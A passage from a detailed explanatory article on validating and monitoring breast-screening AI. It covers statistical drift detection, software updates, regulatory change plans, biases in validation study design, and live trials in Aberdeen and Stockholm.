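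Weekly results vary more than this calculation assumes. The mix of women screened in London changed so much from week to week that the researchers found it hard to distinguish drift from ordinary variation. A service may need to set wider limits or combine several weeks of data.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart combines them by adding up evidence woman by woman. To detect a rise in the recall rate from 5% to 8%, the service adds ln(0.08 ÷ 0.05), or 0.47, for each woman the AI flags and subtracts 0.032 for each woman it doesn't. The total never goes below zero. At a recall rate of 5%, the subtractions outweigh the additions by about 7 points a week, so the total stays near zero. At 8%, the total climbs by about 8 points a week and soon crosses the alarm limit.

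*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used CUSUM charts to detect drift in the performance of research models for mammography. Charting accuracy, unlike charting recall rates, requires waiting for diagnoses. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes formal tests for drift and lists the scarcity of such confirmed outcomes as an open problem.

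### Failures that hardly change the recall rate

In the earlier bell-curve example, the AI flagged 5% of healthy women and 75% of those with cancer. Suppose new image processing blurs the signs of cancer and lowers the scores of women with cancer by one standard deviation, but doesn't change healthy women's scores. Sensitivity drops to 38%, so the AI misses half the cancers it used to flag. The recall rate falls from 5.6% to 5.3%, or three fewer women a week. By the formula above, a programme would need about 45 weeks to notice that change.

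The same failure shows up much sooner in the known cancers. About a dozen cancers are enough to detect a fall from 75% to 38%, and collecting them takes a week and a half of screening plus the time to diagnosis. A programme that lists recent cancers with their AI scores could detect the failure within weeks, while one that monitors only recall would miss it for most of a year.

Opposite shifts can also cancel out. If two machines each screen half the women, and the AI's recall rate rises from 5% to 8% on one and falls from 5% to 2% on the other, the overall rate stays at 5%. Separate charts for each machine would solve this, but each would take longer to show a change because it covers fewer women.

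A programme can allow for some changes in the women screened by comparing the AI's recall rate with the readers', but this comparison can mislead when more women are attending for the first time. In Google's retrospective data, first readers recalled 11.8% of women at first screens, while the AI recalled 7.1%. The overall figures imply that at later screens the readers recalled about 4.5% and the AI about 6.4%. First screens made up 14% of the total. If their share rose to 30%, the readers and the AI would both recall between 6.6% and 6.7% of women overall, and the AI's higher recall rate would disappear without any change in the readers or the software.

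### Signals besides recall

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried to monitor AI without waiting for diagnoses, using chest X-rays rather than mammograms at two NHS trusts. Their system compared new images with the usual ones, tracked the AI's findings on CUSUM charts adjusted for age and sex, and recorded how often readers accepted the AI's results. Several researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

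The AI's findings were mostly stable at the one site with usable data. At the other site, the platform deleted the raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. There was no known fault for the monitoring system to detect, so the study is better evidence that hospitals can run such a system than that it would catch a failure.

More worryingly, it also found that readers at one of the trusts accepted the AI's output more and more often over ten sessions, which may mean that they were coming to rely on it. Disagreement between readers and the AI is an attractive warning signal because it is available immediately, but if readers gradually stop disagreeing, disagreement will fall even though the AI's errors remain.

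*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) recommends tracking disagreement, among other measures. It also tells British departments to compare results across scanners and to be especially alert after any update to the AI or the imaging equipment. Since October 2024, providers have had to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-ray images, including its current version and the year they installed it. The year is too imprecise to match an installation to a jump in weekly recall, and the inventory need not include the X-ray machine's own software.

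Medical physicists could help to detect changes in the mammography machines. The department covered by the British audit's long-term data typically tests each machine every six months by X-raying a phantom, an object that imitates some structures of the breast. De Vries and colleagues suggest that more realistic breast phantoms could help to monitor AI. Because the phantom stays the same, a change in the AI's score for it must come from the machine or the AI. But image processing may treat a phantom differently from a breast, and a six-monthly test could come long after an upgrade.

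If the AI clears some examinations without any human reading, the programme can't use disagreement between the AI and radiologists to detect drift in those examinations. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the images that the AI calls normal. In breast screening, such a sample would contain very few cancers. In the Norwegian test of Vara, the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores had about one screen-detected cancer per 6,700 examinations. If a service screened 1,000 women a week and radiologists read a random tenth of the lowest-scoring 70%, they would find one such cancer about every two years.

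### When the AI itself is updated

A new version can be better overall and still miss cancers that the old one flagged. When Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of Transpara on the same Norwegian mammograms, the newer one moved 58 screen-detected cancers into the top score and 11 out of it. For three of those 11, both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion.

The update would have been hard to detect from the recall rate. The share of examinations with the top score rose from 10.2% to 10.7%, and a service with 1,000 screens a week would need about 24 weeks to detect that change. The share with the lowest score fell from 12.2% to 9.0%. If a programme had let the AI clear only that group, its radiologists would have had to read an additional 3% or so of all examinations after the update.

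A threshold does not always work as well after a software update. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* compared versions of Lunit's software for finding tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The newer version ranked the images better but gave higher scores, so its specificity fell unless users raised the threshold. *Is a score enough?* raises the question of whether radiologists would know that an update had changed what a familiar score meant.

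A programme can check a software update before switching by running the old and new versions on the same stored mammograms, so that any difference in the scores comes from the software. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* summarises a 2025 study in which Taib and colleagues did this with PERFORMS, a set of test cases on which British screening readers check their own skills.

A fixed set of images also helps to explain an alarm in daily use. If the recall rate jumps but the scores on the stored images stay the same, the cause must be the new images or the women being screened. But a set of difficult test cases cannot show what the new version's recall rate will be in ordinary screening, where nearly everyone is healthy, so the programme also needs a recent sample of its own examinations.

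### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Regulators used to review updates mainly one at a time. Lunit's latest mammography version went through such a review in April 2026. Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT MMG (v1.1.10)* gives the acceptance criterion as an AUC above 0.903, and the software reached 0.910. A version could meet that criterion and still recall twice as many women if the threshold were left unchanged.

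A manufacturer uses a predetermined change control plan to describe changes before making them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should include the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still need a new submission.

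Some mammography products already have such plans. *K243679 MammoScreen® (4)* records that in July 2025 the FDA cleared version 4 of MammoScreen, Therapixel's cancer detection software, with a plan. According to the FDA record, DeepHealth's Saige-Dx received clearance in June 2026 without one. Products that look alike to a hospital can therefore have different rules for updates.

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), supports these plans, but device law did not yet provide for them in mid-2026, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*. The agency published draft regulations in May 2026 that would formalise them, according to Chen (2026), in *UK MHRA International Reliance Pathway Draft Regulation 2026 Guide*. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) finds that, for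 updates without re-approval, recent European and American rules both require manufacturers to describe how they collect data and retrain the model, and to monitor its quality in real use.

A plan approved in advance that allowed local threshold changes within stated limits could shorten the time between detecting a shift and correcting it. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before the live test in Aberdeen, but de Vries and colleagues kept the older thresholds because they could not recalibrate within their time and governance constraints. Even with such a plan, the hospital would still need people to collect the data and approve the change.

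A change plan also covers only changes the AI's manufacturer makes to its own product. Updates to an X-ray machine, like the one in Aberdeen, come from a different company. A service that knows the date of such an update can compare the AI's scores from before and after it, and within a week would have enough examinations to detect a jump as large as Aberdeen's.

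## How does the design of a validation study change its answer?

Google's system had a sensitivity of 91.3% or 54.1% on the same British mammograms, depending on which cancers the researchers counted. Other choices, such as which women are in the sample and how many examinations drop out, can also change the result for the same AI. These choices can make either the AI or the radiologists look better than they are. A paper's methods section usually describes them.

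### Which cancers count

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, and 175 of them are diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Radiologists found 80 of these cancers at the screen, 25 were interval cancers, and the next screening round found 70. This mix is close to the one in Google's NHS data. On the first mammograms, the AI flagged 72 of the screen-detected cancers, 6 of the interval cancers and 17 of the next-round cancers.

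| Cancers counted | Number | AI flags | AI sensitivity | Double-reading sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 80 | 72 | 90% | 100% |
| Screen-detected and interval | 105 | 78 | 74% | 76% |
| All three kinds | 175 | 95 | 54% | 46% |

Double reading scores 100% in the first row by definition, so the AI could at best match it there. In the last row the AI scores more than eight points higher than double reading, although neither the AI nor the radiologists changed any decisions.

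The same thing happens with real data. In Bergan and colleagues' Norwegian cohort, Transpara gave its top score to 89.7% of screen-detected cancers, 44.6% of interval cancers, and 79.7% of the two combined. In Southern Denmark, first readers were 0.9 percentage points more sensitive than Lunit's software when Kühl and colleagues counted cancers over two years of follow-up. When next-round and "long-term" cancers were added, the software was 3.6 points more sensitive than first readers (35.1% against 31.5%), with almost the same specificity. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* defines long-term cancers as those diagnosed between two and seven years after the screen.

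Researchers also have to decide whether to count a flagged interval cancer as a detection by the AI. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian simulation, applied two rules to the same data. The strict rule counted every interval cancer as a miss, even if the simulated programme had selected the mammogram for discussion, and the generous rule counted those selections as detections. In the worked example, the AI's sensitivity for the 105 cancers would be 69% under the strict rule and 74% under the generous one. The strict rule amounts to assuming that radiologists would have dismissed all six flagged interval cancers, and the generous rule that they would have acted on all six.

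Which cancers a study counts hardly affects specificity. If only screen-detected cancers count, the AI's 23 flags on later cancers become false alarms, which lowers its specificity by about 0.2 points. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) suggests a larger effect. It compared studies of Transpara and found fewer false positives in those that also counted interval cancers. At one threshold, false positives made up 34% of examinations in a German study without interval cancers and 28% in a Spanish study with them. But the Spanish study had only 15 interval cancers, of which Transpara flagged two, so the six-point difference must have another cause, perhaps differences in the machines or the women screened.

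### Why a cancer that only the AI saw may never be confirmed

Retrospective studies are subject to verification bias because women have a biopsy only if they are recalled, and the original radiologists decided whom to recall years before the AI was run on the mammograms. Further tests soon showed whether the radiologists' suspicions were right. But when only the AI flags a mammogram, the woman isn't tested, so researchers can confirm the finding only if a cancer later appears by itself.

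Suppose the AI flags a real tumour that both radiologists passed as normal. A retrospective study counts the flag as a detection if the woman develops symptoms within the follow-up period, but as a false alarm if she develops them a month after it ends. The flag also counts as a false alarm if the tumour grows too slowly ever to cause symptoms, although a programme using the AI might have found and treated it. Finding such a tumour is overdiagnosis, a harm of screening that a retrospective study cannot detect in the AI's extra flags.

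Tumours that both the AI and the radiologists miss also go uncounted until they cause symptoms or a later screen finds them, so a short follow-up makes both look more sensitive than they are. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021), a review for the UK National Screening Committee, concludes that these studies are more likely to overestimate the AI's sensitivity and underestimate its specificity. However, the AI is at a disadvantage when compared with the original radiologists, because only the radiologists' suspicions led to biopsies.

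Longer follow-up reduces this disadvantage but can cause some of the AI's false positives to be counted as detected cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases, radiologists who knew about the cancer still saw nothing abnormal. Some of those tumours were probably absent at the time of screening, so an AI that flagged the mammogram may have reacted to something else.

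Cushnan and colleagues defend the 39-month rule by arguing that the human readers had the same chance to spot the later cancers. That argument holds for comparing the AI with the readers, provided the sample has the normal mix of the three kinds of cancer, but it does not make 54% a fair estimate of the share of findable cancers the AI finds. The length of follow-up alone can change such figures substantially, as Schurz and colleagues found for double reading in Sweden.

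Checking the AI's false alarms takes even longer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, another Norwegian study, examined women who scored in the top 5% but had no cancer. It counted a woman as having been healthy only after two further negative screening rounds, which took up to six years.

### Consecutive women or a selected sample

Cancer is rare in screening, so researchers often add cancer cases to a sample, which is called enrichment. This distorts the results little if they draw both the cancers and the healthy women at random from one programme. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, which probably tested Transpara, used a sample in which 9% of examinations had cancer, ten times the share in Bergan and colleagues' cohort from the same programme. In the enriched sample, 79.9% of the cancers received the top score, against 79.7% in the cohort.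 Interval cancers made up about a quarter of the cancers in both, which helps explain the agreement.

Enriching a sample with cancer cases raises the positive predictive value. About 7% of the women with a top score in the cohort had cancer, compared with about 47% in the enriched sample. The predictive value from an enriched study is misleading unless the researchers have weighted the results back to the normal frequency of cancer.

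Hand-picked cases are a bigger problem. Some studies in Freeman and colleagues' review chose mammograms by how difficult they looked or left out the obvious cancers. One included 122 women, 74% of whom had cancer, and radiologists had originally missed all of those cancers. Such a sample can show whether AI helps with missed cancers, but it is weak evidence of how AI performs in ordinary screening.

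Reading conditions can also make the AI look better by comparison, because radiologists, unlike AI, read differently when no patient depends on the result. In five small studies, with 1,086 women in total, radiologists read test mammograms in a laboratory, and all five AI systems (or radiologists using them) were more accurate than a single radiologist. In three large studies, with 79,910 women, Freeman and colleagues compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in practice, and 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. Most of the 36 were entries in the DREAM competition, so this result doesn't establish how accurate commercial products are.

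Ciurescu and colleagues found no sign that enrichment raises the AUC too. The average AUC was 0.891 in five enriched studies and 0.889 in nine studies of whole screening populations. The confidence interval for the enriched group runs from 0.831 to 0.932, so there could still be a difference of several points. Their enriched group also mixes random samples, such as the Stockholm one, with laboratory test sets, so how researchers picked the cases is more informative than whether they call the sample enriched.

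### Women who drop out of the count

Most studies exclude some examinations. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* started with 125,000 women and analysed 115,973. It excluded women for reasons that included breast implants, poor images, missing or extra views, and follow-up too incomplete to establish whether they had cancer. The proportion excluded ranged from 5.6% to 9.5%, depending on the service.

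Leaving out examinations that the software cannot process makes the software look more useful than it is. If the AI in the worked example could not process 7% of examinations, and these contained 7% of the cancers, it would flag about 88 of the 175 cancers. Its sensitivity would be about 50% for everyone screened, compared with 54% for the examinations it processed. The workload saving is also smaller when these examinations are counted. Replacing the second reader should halve the number of human readings before arbitration, but Google's researchers estimated a reduction of 46.4% because two people still had to read the examinations the AI could not process.

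Incomplete follow-up is harder to notice, and it can inflate the measured sensitivity of both the AI and double reading. Suppose the programme's records miss 10 of the 25 interval cancers, including 2 that the AI flagged. Measured sensitivity for screen-detected and interval cancers combined then rises from 74% to 80% for the AI and by more, from 76% to 84%, for double reading.

Google's researchers found that local databases missed interval cancers, so they added randomly chosen ones until each service matched its national figure, taking some from as early as 2011 and as late as 2018. They also replaced women who had no later mammogram with similar women who had one, but kept those who were too old to be invited again. This makes it more certain that the "normal" women were healthy, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have removed women who struggle to attend regularly. A good result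 in the remaining women would not show that the AI works equally well for those who were removed.

A flow chart that starts with everyone screened shows such losses. The Norwegian study of high scores kept 129,385 of 130,031 examinations, and a loss of 0.5% can hardly have changed its accuracy figures. It excluded, among others, women who reported symptoms at the screen, whose cancers may be easier to find.

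### Flags in the wrong place

An AI that flags 6% of women at random would also flag about 6% of the women who later develop cancer, and a study that checks only whether an examination was flagged, not where the mark was, would count these as detections. It would also count a detection if the software marked a harmless spot in a breast that has a tumour elsewhere. The radiologists who check the mark would probably dismiss it, so the woman's recall would depend on luck.

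At two of the services that tested Google's system, researchers marked the true position of each tumour. They counted a hit if the AI's mark and the tumour overlapped by more than a tenth of the total area they covered, and a radiologist checked the doubtful cases. Sensitivity at these services was 61% for whole examinations and 55% for lesions.

The loss is mostly among the later cancers. Among the next-round cancers that Google's system flagged, it marked the correct breast in 86% and the lesion in 53%, and the results for interval cancers were similar. If these proportions held in the worked example, and all 72 flags on screen-detected cancers were in the right place, the AI would have located about 84 or 85 of the 175 cancers (48%), only slightly more than the 46% for double reading.

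*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* suggests the same, though it included only 46 cancers. The AI marked the right place in 16 of them and the wrong place in 11. A study that scored whole examinations, without checking the location of the marks, could have counted all 27 as detected.

Few studies report where on the mammogram the AI marked a cancer. Only one of the seven in Zeng and colleagues' review did, and the reviewers note that there is no agreed definition of a location error. When a paper emphasises how many future cancers the AI detected but gives no locations, the true number is probably lower than reported.

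### How much worse the AI may be

Many validation studies try to show that the AI is "non-inferior", meaning not worse than a radiologist by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The AI passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference stays within the margin. Google's researchers used a margin of five percentage points, as did Cushnan and colleagues. Cushnan and colleagues said that ten points is the traditional choice, but thought that even five might be too many.

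They had good reason for doubt. In the worked example, 9,825 of the 10,000 women have no cancer. A radiologist with a specificity of 95% would recall 491 of them by mistake, and an AI with a specificity of 90% would recall 982, so a five-point drop in specificity doubles the false positives. Google's system was well within the margin on specificity but still had about a fifth more false positives than the first readers.

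Relative margins can be even looser. A relative margin of 10% would allow specificity to fall from 95% to 85.5%, which almost triples the false alarms. Sharma and colleagues used 10% relative margins for Mia, but they also applied one to the recall rate, where 10% is a strict limit. Readers can avoid this problem by ignoring the word "non-inferior" and calculating how many extra recalls and missed cancers the result would mean per 10,000 women.

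### The vendor and its training images

Vendors have an interest in a good result, and their employees take part in many validation studies. How much this matters depends on which decisions those employees could influence. In Aberdeen, Kheiron ran the software without seeing the outcomes. Google's employees were more closely involved in the NHS study. Its first author works for Google, and according to the paper, the data collection and analysis were not blind. However, the researchers registered the study and fixed the margin and the main comparison in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

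It is uncertain how much vendor involvement changes results in this field. Ciurescu and colleagues found that neither publication year nor study design explained the variation in AUC, but they did not test vendor authorship. Vendor involvement could affect the choice of threshold, for example, which could matter most in a small study.

Overlap between training and test images also favours the AI. The clearest form is testing on women whose images the vendor has already used. This is easy to prevent if someone keeps a record of which images each company received, as the British database behind the NHS studies does. Even when these women are excluded, test images from the same hospitals and machines as the training images resemble them more than images from a foreign programme would.

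Ciurescu and colleagues report a pattern that could arise if software performs better on images similar to those it was trained on. The average AUC was 0.928 in four European studies, 0.906 in four from North America and 0.840 in six from elsewhere, and three of the four European studies tested systems developed on European data. They warn against attributing the differences to geography, because products, versions and reading practices also differed. The AUCs were also not all calculated the same way. The lowest, 0.80 from South Korea, appears to be based on a single threshold, which understates how well the software ranked the women. The regional gap is therefore weak evidence that training on similar images helps.

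### The NHS pilot of independent validation

Two English health bodies, NHSX and Public Health England, wanted to find out how the NHS could test commercial mammography AI itself. The resulting pilot by Cushnan and colleagues used mammograms from two screening centres, in Guildford and south-west London.

The main sample was 26,000 women chosen to match everyone screened there between 2013 and 2015 in age, ethnicity and cancer rate. Within 39 months, 526 of them were diagnosed with cancer: 253 at the screen, 84 between screens and 189 at the next round. A second sample included only cancer cases, about 2,050 examinations from 1,589 women, so that the researchers could compare results by type and grade of cancer.

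The researchers ran the AI at two thresholds. At the threshold that matched the second readers' average specificity, the AI recalled as many women as the second readers but disagreed with the first readers more often than the second readers did. It missed some cancers that the readers had found and flagged some interval and next-round cancers that both readers had passed. Flagging those cancers could be useful, but the extra disagreements would send more cases to arbitration, which takes much longer than an ordinary reading. At the threshold that the vendor recommended for clinical use, sensitivity was significantly higher and specificity was lower.

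The researchers had also asked for each woman's score and the location of each finding, but the vendor declined and provided only a yes or no at each threshold. Without the scores, nobody could work out how a third threshold would have performed. The researchers also could not check whether a flag on an earlier mammogram pointed to the cancer found later, because they had no locations. They considered this check essential for judging the extra detections.

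The researchers recommend that future validations require any output that clinicians will need, such as the locations of suspicious findings. The sample should represent the screened population, include the normal share of interval and next-round cancers, and keep the examinations that the product is likely to reject. Separate enriched samples can cover small groups, less common machines and technically poor images. The researchers also want results reported at both the vendor's clinical threshold and a standard one, so that products can be compared, and they want validations to check whether the software's warning messages are clear.

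About 93% of the women in the pilot were screened on Hologic machines, so it could not show how well the product works with other makes. The paper also does not name the product or give its accuracy, so a hospital cannot use it to choose an AI, though it is a useful guide to running a validation.

### What the systematic reviews found

Reviewers usually judge these studies with QUADAS-2, a tool that covers how researchers selected patients, ran the test, established who had the disease, and handled timing and missing data. Early reviews were highly critical. Of the 12 studies in Freeman and colleagues' review, seven had less than two years of follow-up for women without a positive screen, and only one used a threshold fixed beforehand. Anderson, Marinovich and colleagues (2022), in *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, found that only 2 of 13 studies had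 used a regional cancer registry to establish who had cancer.

Later reviews cover far more women. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) included about a million examinations and still named verification bias as the main limitation.

| Review | Studies | Concerns about the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 11 studies (8 high risk of bias, 3 unclear) |
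| Anderson and colleagues, 2022 | 13 | 9 studies |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2024 | 7 | 2 studies at high risk |
| Sossavi and colleagues, January 2026 | 13 | 6 studies unclear |
| Ciurescu and colleagues, September 2026 | 26 | About 5 studies |

The table suggests steady improvement, and some of it is probably real, since the Danish, Norwegian and Australian studies all used registries. But Ciurescu and colleagues included only studies that followed healthy women for at least 12 months, which excluded some of the weakest studies before any were rated. Reviewers also apply the rating tool differently. Sossavi and colleagues give incompatible counts, stating that 11 of their 13 studies included interval cancers but also that six reported only screen-detected cancers.

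Other weaknesses persist. Castelo Branco and colleagues found that 29 of 30 external validations were retrospective. Ciurescu and colleagues found that patient selection was the weakest area in their review, with 10 of 26 studies at high risk of bias, and that three studies had tuned the threshold on the test data. They rate the certainty of the average AUC, 0.890, as very low. They estimate that the AUC in a new programme could plausibly be anywhere from 0.731 to 0.960, a range too wide to help a programme choose a product. Their first round of screening also found only 18 of the 24 eligible studies in their records, and they needed a second procedure and citation searches to recover the rest.

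### A checklist for judging a validation paper

| What to check | Warning sign | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which cancers count | Original double reading has a sensitivity near 100% | Favours the radiologists |
| How researchers found later cancers | No registry, or far fewer interval cancers than the programme normally has | Both look too sensitive, the radiologists more so |
| Who is in the sample | Hand-picked cases, or radiologists reading in a laboratory | Comparison may not hold in practice |
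| How common cancer is | Well above 1% at the screen, with no reweighting | Predictive value too high |
| Who dropped out | No flow chart, or exclusions that match the product's limits | Favours the AI |
| Where the threshold came from | Researchers chose it on the test data | Hides a threshold that does not carry over |
| Location of findings | Results only for whole examinations | Favours the AI, mostly on later cancers |
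| Non-inferiority margin | Five points or more on specificity | The AI can pass with twice the false alarms |
| The vendor's role | Staff had access to outcomes, or the company withheld scores | Probably favours the AI |
| Training images | No list of countries, sites and machines | Result may be too good for a new programme |

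## What can external validation establish, and what needs a trial?

Even when a validation study passes every check in that table, a programme may still be unsure whether to use the software. The study uses old mammograms, and no radiologist saw the AI's output when deciding whom to recall, so it can't show whether screening improves when radiologists work with the AI. Prospective studies, which run the software on new mammograms as women attend screening, have begun to answer that question.

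### From local images to a benefit for women

The case for using AI in screening rests on the claims in the table. Each depends on the claims above it and is harder to test than they are.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a retrospective validation can show |
|---|---|---|
| The software runs on local images | A count of examinations it processes and refuses | Most of it, though faults in data transfer appear only in live use |
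| It ranks cancers above normal mammograms | Scores and complete follow-up | Yes |
| Its threshold gives a tolerable recall rate | Scores from current machines, then decisions by readers | How many women the AI flags, but not how many the programme recalls |
| Readers using it find more cancers or save work | A live study | Only a simulation |
| Fewer interval cancers follow | A comparison group and years of follow-up, ideally in a randomised trial | No |
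| Women live longer or need milder treatment, without too much added harm | Very large groups followed for many years | No |

Retrospective data can't show how people will act on the AI's output, so a simulation of a new workflow has to make assumptions about it. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026), an editorial, describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, which projected that AI triage could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers. That projection holds only if radiologists read as well as before when they know the AI's result and see a different mix of cases. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, 2024) included readers' reactions to the AI when comparing workflows, but it also used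 past mammograms.

The extra cancers that AI flags are also hard to confirm in a retrospective study. A live study removes much of this verification bias because women recalled on the AI's advice have further tests. But a higher detection rate could mean that the AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, that it adds to overdiagnosis by finding harmless ones, or both. The interval cancer rate helps to distinguish these effects. It should fall if the AI catches tumours that would have caused symptoms before the next screen, but detecting harmless tumours leaves it unchanged.

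### Aberdeen before and after

Aberdeen's screening service ran Mia on past mammograms and later used it live, which allows a direct test of whether retrospective results predict results in practice. In the live study, GEMINI, two readers first read each woman's mammogram as usual, without seeing Mia's output. If Mia flagged a woman for recall and the readers had not, arbiters looked at her mammogram again with Mia's marks. This happened for 1,345 of the 10,889 women. The arbiters recalled 55 of them, 11 of whom had cancer.

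| | Retrospective study | GEMINI |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms taken | 2016–2019 | February to October 2023 |
| Mia version | 2.0.1 | 3 |
| Thresholds | Set on local mammograms | Based on the retrospective data, not recalibrated |
| Women in the test | 45,444 | 10,889 |
| Flagged by Mia | 13.0% | 14.6% |
| Extra cancers found because of Mia | Not measurable; Mia flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers | 11 |

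The retrospective study predicted Mia's flagging rate fairly well. The rate rose slightly, but by more than four standard errors, so chance differences in who attended are unlikely to explain the rise alone. Other possible causes include the change in X-ray software, which de Vries and colleagues consider, and the new version of Mia.

The forecast of extra cancers was much vaguer. The 47 interval cancers that Mia had flagged amount to 1.0 per 1,000 women, and the 11 extra cancers in GEMINI also come to 1.0 per 1,000, but this match is partly luck. Reviewers had seen a clear lesion on the earlier mammogram in only three of the 47 cases, so arbiters might have dismissed nearly all of those flags. The 11 cancers in GEMINI would not all have become interval cancers, either. Some would probably have been found at the next screen, and four were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined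 to a milk duct, which in some women never become dangerous. From the interval cancers alone, a forecaster in 2019 could have defended any figure from under 0.1 to 1.0 per 1,000. GEMINI's estimate is also imprecise, since 11 cancers are compatible with a true rate from 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000.

Part of the gain came from people reversing earlier decisions not to recall. Arbiters had already considered four of the 11 women after ordinary double reading and decided against recalling them. A second discussion might have reversed some of those decisions even without Mia.

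The arbiters' reasons for dismissing the other flags also explain why a retrospective false-positive rate is a poor guide to recalls. They dismissed 54% of these cases because they saw no notable change since the last screen, and 30% because the marked area looked benign. About 90% of the reviews took a minute or less. Mia's flags therefore burdened the service much less than a false-positive rate of about 12% suggests.

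GEMINI's main result combines live use with simulation. Live use alone raised the recall rate by 11.3% and the reading workload by 6%. De Vries and colleagues then simulated a workflow in which Mia also replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need recall. The combined result was 10.4% more cancers detected, a 0.8% lower recall rate and up to 31% less reading. In reality, two people read every mammogram, so nobody yet knows how the first reader would behave without a human colleague to catch mistakes. The reading saving also falls to 25% if a service uses two arbiters per case and to 19% if it uses three.

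These gains apply only to women whose mammograms Mia could read. Including the examinations it could not read lowers the number of extra cancers detected from 1.0 to 0.9 per 1,000. Measuring interval cancers will take three years of follow-up, so GEMINI can't yet show whether the extra detections spared women a later diagnosis.

### When only the AI raises the alarm

The arbiters in Aberdeen rejected 96% of the flags that only Mia had raised, and radiologists in Stockholm rejected almost the same share of those raised only by a different product, Lunit INSIGHT MMG 1.1.6. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the Stockholm trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which used the AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists. If any of the three flagged an examination as suspicious, two radiologists discussed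 it and could see the AI's findings.

The number of extra cancers per woman screened is a product of three shares:

Extra cancers = share flagged only by the AI × share of those recalled × share of those with cancer

| | GEMINI | ScreenTrustCAD |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,889 | 55,581 |
| Flagged only by the AI | 1,345 (12.4%) | 1,898 (3.4%) |
| Of those, recalled | 55 (4.1%) | 87 (4.6%) |
| Of those, diagnosed with cancer | 11 (20%) | 19 (22%) |
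| Extra cancers per 1,000 women | 1.0 | 0.3 |

A retrospective validation can measure the first share, because that requires only the AI's flags and the original decisions. The other two shares also depend on what readers do with the flags and what the tests then find. These two shares were similar across two countries and two products, which is encouraging for forecasting an AI's effect, but the evidence comes from only two studies.

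Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the Stockholm radiologists were too quick to dismiss AI-only flags because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing. A later analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, supports this. Among recalled women, cancer was more common when the AI had flagged the mammogram than when a radiologist had, as one would expect if the radiologists needed stronger signs of cancer to act on the AI's flags. Some of the 1,811 women whose AI-only flags were dismissed may therefore have had cancer.

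The trial also gives a rough measure of verification bias. The two radiologists' readings led to 250 cancer diagnoses and the AI's to 246, with 227 in common. A retrospective study that counted only the radiologists' cancers would have credited the AI with 227 of 250, or 91%, and the radiologists with all of them. In the trial, where the AI's flags could also lead to a biopsy, its readings led to nearly as many diagnoses as the radiologists'. An earlier retrospective study had suggested that the AI reading alone would find fewer cancers than double reading, so the retrospective evidence underestimated the AI's performance in this case.

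Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have found 261 cancers instead of 250, at a recall rate of 2.80% instead of 2.93%. The gain is only 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women, but radiologists would do half as many initial readings. As in Aberdeen, no radiologist was replaced in practice. Two radiologists and the AI read every woman's mammograms, so the trial has no group without AI in which to compare interval cancers.

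The researchers set the threshold using 6,625 mammograms taken between 2012 and 2015 at two Stockholm hospitals, on the same make of machine. They chose the score at which the AI plus one radiologist would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. Dembrower and colleagues report an actual increase of 4% in their main result, but 6% where they discuss this target. Both figures are above 2%, so careful local calibration on older mammograms missed its target, though the miss did no harm.

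Sweden was probably a new country for the software, since Lunit does not list it among the source countries for its research and did not use images from the two Stockholm hospitals in development. The researchers chose Lunit's product because it came first in a 2020 comparison of three commercial systems on mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital. This was evidently the Stockholm study by Salim and colleagues, which withheld the product names. The retrospective comparison therefore identified a product that later performed well in a trial on a different make of machine.

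### MASAI and interval cancers

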